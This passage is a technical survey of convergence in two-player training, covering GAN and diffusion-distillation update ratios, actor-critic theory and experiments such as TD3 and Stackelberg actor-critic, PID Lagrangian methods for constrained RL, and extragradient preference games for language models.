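DMD2, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on updating its networks at different rates. One network estimates how to make a sample more typical of real data, and a second estimates how to make it more typical of the student's own output. The difference between the two estimates gives the direction of the student's update. The second network has to track the student's output, which changes throughout training. Training became unstable when Yin and colleagues removed an extra loss that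 had anchored the student to the original model's images. They restored stability by updating the second network five times for each student update, and they also added a discriminator trained on real images.

This is closer to the two-timescale theorem than the original GAN experiments were, because the network that has to track the other one gets more updates. But the ratio is still a constant that the developers chose by experiment, while the theorem requires it to tend to infinity.

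For very large models, an exact gradient penalty is hard to compute, because it requires differentiating through a gradient. A ByteDance team led by Shanchuan Lin avoided this in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025). They add a little Gaussian noise to each real sample and penalize the change in the discriminator's score:

(D(x) − D(x + σn))²,

where n is standard Gaussian noise. If σ is small, the change in the score is about σ times the component of the discriminator's slope in the direction n. Averaged over n, the penalty is therefore about

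σ²‖slope of D at x‖²,

which is R1 apart from a constant. It needs only one extra evaluation of the discriminator and ordinary gradients. Without it, the team found that training collapsed.

The team's follow-up, *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025), switched to R3GAN's relativistic loss and approximated both R1 and R2 in this way. These systems all train with standard adaptive optimizers. Their developers stabilized them through the loss, the penalty or the number of updates per player, not with extragradient, optimistic steps or negative momentum.

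## Actor-critic methods: theory and experiments

An actor and a critic can cycle during training, much as a generator and a discriminator do. But unlike the players in the game xy, the critic has a definite target to fit when the actor is fixed, and fitting it damps the oscillation. How well actor-critic training converges depends largely on whether this damping persists in realistic settings.

### The likeness to GANs and its limits

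In both GANs and actor-critic methods, only one of the two models receives outside information. The discriminator receives real samples, and the critic receives rewards. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradients, and the actor learns from the critic's.

Pfau and Vinyals frame a GAN as an actor-critic method in an environment where the actor has no influence on the reward. An action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows either this image or a real one, chosen at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real. The true gradient of the actor's expected reward is therefore always zero. But the critic learns which features predict a reward, and the actor changes its images to include them. The reward doesn't rise, so the critic lowers its rating of those features, and the actor changes its images again.

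In ordinary reinforcement learning, actions affect the reward. If the critic correctly estimates that an action is good, the actor gains by moving towards it, and the estimate needs no correction. The critic's loss is its prediction error, which can be zero whether the policy is good or bad, so the game is usually not zero-sum.

Only some stabilizing techniques carry over between actor-critic methods and GANs. Many actor-critic methods train the critic on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Pfau and Vinyals tried this with GANs by storing old generated images, but couldn't get correct samples even for simple distributions.

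### A small example with damping

Suppose that the reward for an action a is −a²/2, so the best action is 0 and the true slope of the reward is −a. The critic's estimate of this slope is w. The actor follows the estimate at rate r, and the critic corrects it at rate s:

da/dt = rw,  dw/dt = s(−a − w).

The eigenvalues q of this system solve

q² + sq + rs = 0.

This is the equation for a weight on a spring, with friction s. The pair oscillates if s is below 4r, and the oscillation then dies out at rate s/2. The table shows what happens when r is 0.1.

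| Critic's rate s | Eigenvalues | Time to halve the distance in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.005 ± 0.031i | 139 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.087i | 14 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 (twice) | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.14 and −0.36 | 5.0 |
| 10 | −0.10 and −9.9 | 6.9 |

With s = 0.01, one lap takes about 200 units of time, and each lap reduces the distance to about 37% of its previous value. With s = 0.5, there is no oscillation. A much faster critic doesn't help further, because the actor then climbs the true slope at its own rate of 0.1.

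The friction comes from the term −sw, since the critic's loss, (w + a)²/2, curves upwards in w. The function xy has no such curvature and therefore no friction. The friction also helps with discrete steps. If r and s are the step sizes and the pair oscillates, each simultaneous step multiplies areas by 1 − s + rs, which is below 1 whenever r is below 1. On xy, the corresponding factor is 1 + h², which always exceeds 1.

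### How the damping can disappear

Most critics learn by bootstrapping, which means that their target includes their own estimate for the next state. Suppose that a small change in w changes the estimate for the next state k times as much as the estimate for the current one. If γ is the discount factor, the critic's equation becomes

dw/dt = s(−a + γkw − w).

The friction falls from s to s(1 − γk). The pair follows closed orbits if γk equals 1, as it does on the objective xy, and spirals outwards if γk exceeds 1.

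If the critic has a single weight and learns from the states that the current policy visits in the long run, k is at most 1 on average. Some friction then remains, but it may be only 1% of the original amount when γ = 0.99. A replay buffer removes this guarantee because its data come from older policies.

For a critic with r = 0.1, s = 0.5 and γk = 0.99, bootstrapping makes the pair oscillate, and each lap of the flow reduces the distance by only 7%. Discrete steps of the same sizes diverge, because the condition for convergence while the pair oscillates is now r < 1 − γk.

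The form of the critic's estimate can also weaken the damping. Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, study a one-step task in which the reward is −a²/5 and the critic estimates it as wa. The critic minimizes its squared error at the current action only:

(wa + a²/5)².

The curvature of this loss in w is 2a², which vanishes at the solution, a = w = 0. Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary gradient updates converged but cycled significantly on the way. If both players learn at rate 1, the amplitude of a's oscillation eventually shrinks like 1.65/√t. Each cycle reduces the amplitude by about a fifth when it is near 0.1, but by only about 2% when it is near 0.01.

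Exploration restores the damping in this task. If the critic learns from actions that vary around a with variance v, the curvature at the solution is 2v. For v below 1.2, the oscillation dies out exponentially at rate v.

### Convergence with a faster critic

The classic convergence theorem comes from Konda and Tsitsiklis's 1999 conference paper, *Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They applied Borkar's two-timescale argument, in which the slow player, here the actor, is almost stationary relative to the fast one, the critic.

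Their critic doesn't need to learn the value of every action in every state. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of

(value of the action) × (gradient of the log-probability of the action).

Any part of the value function that is uncorrelated with all components of the second factor averages out, so the critic only has to learn the rest, which has at most as many dimensions as the actor has weights. A linear critic can represent this part if its features include the components of the second factor.

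The theorem makes these main assumptions:

- The critic is linear in its weights and includes the features just described. These features stay clearly independent of one another for every policy.
- The policy changes smoothly with the actor's weights, and under every policy the process keeps returning to all states.
- The step sizes satisfy Borkar's conditions, so the ratio of the actor's to the critic's tends to zero.
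- The actor takes smaller steps when the critic's weights are large.

The journal version, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, makes a slightly stronger assumption, that some power of the ratio has a finite sum. This holds if the ratio shrinks like any power of 1/t, but not if it shrinks like 1/log t.

The result depends on how much weight the critic's training gives to distant rewards. If the critic learns from complete observed sequences of rewards, the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, with probability 1, though it may be larger in between. The gradient converges to zero if the actor's weights also stay bounded. If the critic bootstraps, the gradient repeatedly falls below any chosen ε, provided that distant rewards get enough weight.

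Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, added a convergence rate. Their analysis covers a linear critic trained by one-step bootstrapping, with the actor and critic both learning from a single continuous run of the environment. The critic's features don't have to match the policy, but if they can't represent its value function, an error remains. The main extra assumptions are that the influence of the starting state decays exponentially fast and that the critic's average update has damping of at least λ > 0 for every policy. The second assumption rules out the loss of damping in the bootstrapping example.

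If the actor's step size shrinks like t^(−σ) and the critic's like t^(−ν), the bound on the smallest expected squared gradient norm so far has three main terms, apart from logarithms:

1/t^(1−σ) + 1/t^ν + 1/t^(2(σ−ν)).

The first term grows if the actor's steps shrink too quickly. The second comes mainly from noise in the critic's updates, and the third from the critic's target moving as the policy changes. Choosing σ = 3/5 and ν = 2/5 makes all three equal to t^(−2/5). The timescale ratio then grows like t^(1/5), which is only about 16 after a million steps.

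For a linear critic, *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) proves a lower bound on the probability that the actor enters a safe region by a certain step and stays there. A best-iterate guarantee doesn't bound this probability.

### Convergence at proportional speeds

The theorems above show that a growing ratio of the critic's step size to the actor's is sufficient for convergence, but not that it is necessary. Later work proves convergence with a constant ratio, which researchers call the single-timescale setting, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the traditional view that convergence requires the critic to learn faster than the actor.

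*A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm* (Di Castro and Meir, 2010) gave an early proof, but it guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of a local maximum of the average reward. *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Chen and Zhao, 2022) proved a stronger result for nearly the same algorithm and assumptions that Wu and colleagues used. For a run of T steps, the critic's step size is 1/√T and the actor's is c/√T, where c must be below a problem-dependent threshold. The squared gradient norm, averaged over the run, then shrinks like 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors and the critic's approximation error.

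The proof has to treat both players together, because neither settles before the other. In simplified form, it shows that

actor's error ≤ noise + p × (critic's error),
critic's error ≤ noise + cq × (actor's error),

where p and q are constants. The factor c appears in the second line because the critic's target moves only when the actor does. If cpq is below 1, substituting one inequality into the other shows that both errors are small. Chen and Zhao need an extra assumption for this, that the long-run distribution of states changes smoothly enough with the policy.

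The table compares the number of samples needed to reduce the squared gradient norm to ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the critic's approximation error. In the first row, the critic restarts and takes many steps before each actor update.

| Critic's speed | Samples | Increase in samples when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| many critic steps per actor step | ε^(−4) | 16 times |
| ratio grows during the run | ε^(−2.5) | 5.7 times |
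| ratio stays constant | ε^(−2) | 4 times |

Chen and Zhao attribute the differences to how well each method uses its data. Restarting the critic discards what it learned about an almost identical policy, and a growing ratio slows the actor more than necessary. However, the table compares proven upper bounds, so it doesn't show that the first two approaches must be slower.

A growing ratio is therefore convenient for the proof but not necessary under these assumptions. Some separation may still be necessary, as a variant of the small example shows. Suppose that the critic's estimate is wa + (m/2)a², where m is positive and fixed, and the critic learns only w. Its estimate has the wrong shape, since the true reward curves downwards. The equations become

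da/dt = r(w + ma),  dw/dt = s(−a − w − ma),

and their Jacobian has trace mr − s and determinant rs. The pair converges only if s is above mr. With m = 3, the critic must learn more than three times as fast as the actor, but the ratio never has to grow. With m = 0, any ratio works.

*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) reverses the usual speeds, making the actor learn faster than the critic, for policies and values stored in a table. With a slow actor, the method resembles policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it. With a fast actor, it resembles value iteration, which updates the values as if the policy always chose the action with the highest estimated value. The paper proves that the reversed method converges, and in its experiments the two versions performed about equally well.

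More recent results aim for globally good policies and stronger guarantees, not just a small gradient:

- *Global Optimality of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic under Continuous State-Action Space* (2025) covers the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. With a small constant step-size ratio, the errors of the actor and critic shrink like 1/√T, and the actor approaches the globally optimal policy.
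- *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2024) analyzes the basic algorithm with tables, one sample per step and no replay buffer. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) then shows that momentum reduces the samples needed to come within ε of the best return from order ε^(−3) to ε^(−2).
- *Achieving ε^(−2) Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) proves a nearly optimal rate for the last iterate. The actor and critic update together, and the critic can learn from data that a different policy collected.

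None of the results for linear or tabular critics covers the deep networks that practitioners usually train.

### Target networks and delayed updates

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) studies deep actor-critic training on simulated robots. It starts from DDPG, in which the actor follows the slope of the critic's estimate directly, as in the small example. When training the critic, DDPG estimates the value of the next state with target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the actor and critic.

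An experiment on Hopper, a one-legged robot, varied how quickly the target networks followed the current ones. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates converged to similar values at every speed, even without a separate target network. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast-moving target networks led to highly divergent estimates, so the critic was unstable only in combination with the actor.

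The small example with bootstrapping shows the same pattern. Take r = 0.1, s = 0.5 and γk = 0.99 again. With a fixed actor, the critic's error shrinks by 0.5% per step. If the actor learns too, the pair diverges by about 2.2% per step. Now let the critic bootstrap from a copy u, which moves 0.5% of the way towards w at each step:

w⁺ = w + s(−a + γku − w),  u⁺ = u + 0.005(w − u).

The oscillation disappears, and the error eventually shrinks by about 0.5% per step. Because u hardly changes in the short run, the critic regains nearly all the damping that bootstrapping had removed.

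Fujimoto and colleagues instead attribute the divergence to errors in the critic's estimates. These errors make some actions look better than they are, and the actor moves towards those actions. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated values on to earlier states. This feedback can produce divergence without any rotation, so their experiment doesn't show which mechanism caused the divergence.

Fujimoto and colleagues combined three changes in a method called TD3. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates as the target. It also adds a little noise to the target policy's actions, so that the target doesn't depend on a narrow peak in the critics' estimates. Finally, it updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates. This delay acts like a constant timescale ratio of about 2, whereas the ratio in the two-timescale theorem grows. Fujimoto and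 colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce errors further, but it would have left the actor with too few updates.

The table shows average returns at the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps on each robot. "Retuned DDPG" has TD3's networks and settings but none of its three changes.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
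| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without the lower of two estimates | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with the delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |

Removing the delay reduced the return by 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant but slightly increased it on the other two robots. The Ant result is weak evidence, because TD3's best scores there had a standard deviation of about 1,000 across runs. Using the lower of two estimates mattered far more on three of the four robots. This suggests that overestimation was a bigger problem in these tasks than the relative speed of the two players.

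Even so, the delay halved the number of actor updates, which saves computation, and gave similar or better results on three robots. It also slows the target networks' updates, which may explain part of its benefit on Hopper.

### Stackelberg actor-critic

The actor can also take the critic's response into account directly. Let J be the actor's objective and L the critic's loss. Ordinary actor-critic follows ∂J/∂a, which treats the critic as fixed. The Stackelberg version instead uses

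∂J/∂a − (∂²L/∂w∂a)(∂²L/∂w²)⁻¹ ∂J/∂w.

The second term estimates how the critic's best response would change if the actor moved, and how this would affect the actor's objective.

In Zheng and colleagues' example, the critic estimates the reward as wa, so the ordinary actor update follows w. The Stackelberg update instead follows −w − 0.6a. Once the critic reaches its best response, w = −a/5, the Stackelberg update equals −0.4a, the true slope of the reward. The new term, −0.6a, damps the actor directly, and the cycling disappeared in their simulations. Convergence is still slow near the solution, with the error shrinking like 1/√t, because the critic's curvature still vanishes at the solution.

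Zheng and colleagues also proved that the method converges locally to a stable equilibrium of the leader-follower game. The theorem requires unbiased gradient estimates and a critic that becomes infinitely faster than the actor. Unbiased estimates are hard to get because the correction multiplies several averages, and estimating them all from the same data generally introduces bias.

They then added the correction to three methods and compared learning curves on simulated control tasks:

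- For a basic actor-critic method, the Stackelberg version did best on every task when the critic took several steps per actor step. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, it did better with one critic step than the ordinary method did with 80.
- For DDPG, making the actor the leader clearly improved the results on every task. Making the critic the leader also helped overall, but not on Walker2d.
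- For soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for staying random, the differences were small.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the reward for randomness already gives the game better curvature, so there is less cycling left to remove. In the one-step example, adding this reward made both kinds of update converge much faster. But the robot experiments measured returns and did not measure cycling, so they don't show that less cycling caused the improvements.

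A critic network's second-derivative matrix can be nearly singular, so the method adds λ times the identity matrix to it before inverting. As λ grows, the correction shrinks and the update approaches the ordinary one. Zheng and colleagues used λ = 0 on CartPole but λ = 500 on the continuous control tasks, so the correction may have been small on those tasks.

A leader update takes about 15 times as much computation as a normal gradient, but total training time only roughly doubled because collecting experience took most of the time.

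### Constrained policies and preference games

Some reinforcement learning problems are true min-max problems. A common one is to maximize reward while keeping a cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. The policy minimizes a Lagrangian, and the multiplier for the cost limit maximizes it. If we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the Lagrangian is linear in both players' variables, so oscillation is likely. Let v be the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, and u the multiplier's distance from its correct value. In the simplest model,

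dv/dt = −u,  du/dt = v,

which gives the same circles as xy. During half of each lap, the policy violates the constraint.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a control problem. The usual multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Their method adds a term proportional to the current violation and another that responds to its rate of change. In the simple model, the proportional term changes the first equation to dv/dt = −u − Kv, which adds friction K. The method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses optimistic updates for both players and proves that the last iterate converges for step sizes below 1/2 when the players update these action frequencies directly. Even with the multiplier fixed at its correct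 value, several policies can be optimal for the combined reward, including some that violate the constraint, so fixing the multiplier wouldn't be enough.

Another min-max problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. The usual approach gives each response a score, but scores cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A preference game avoids scores by having two models compete to produce the response that people prefer. When preferences are circular, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and simple learning rules can cycle among the three responses. Averaging would require keeping many versions of a large model, so last-iterate convergence is especially useful here. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses extragradient updates to achieve it, and magnetic preference optimization (2024) has the same aim.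 Developers often also penalize a model for moving far from its starting version, which helps convergence but generally moves the equilibrium towards the starting model.
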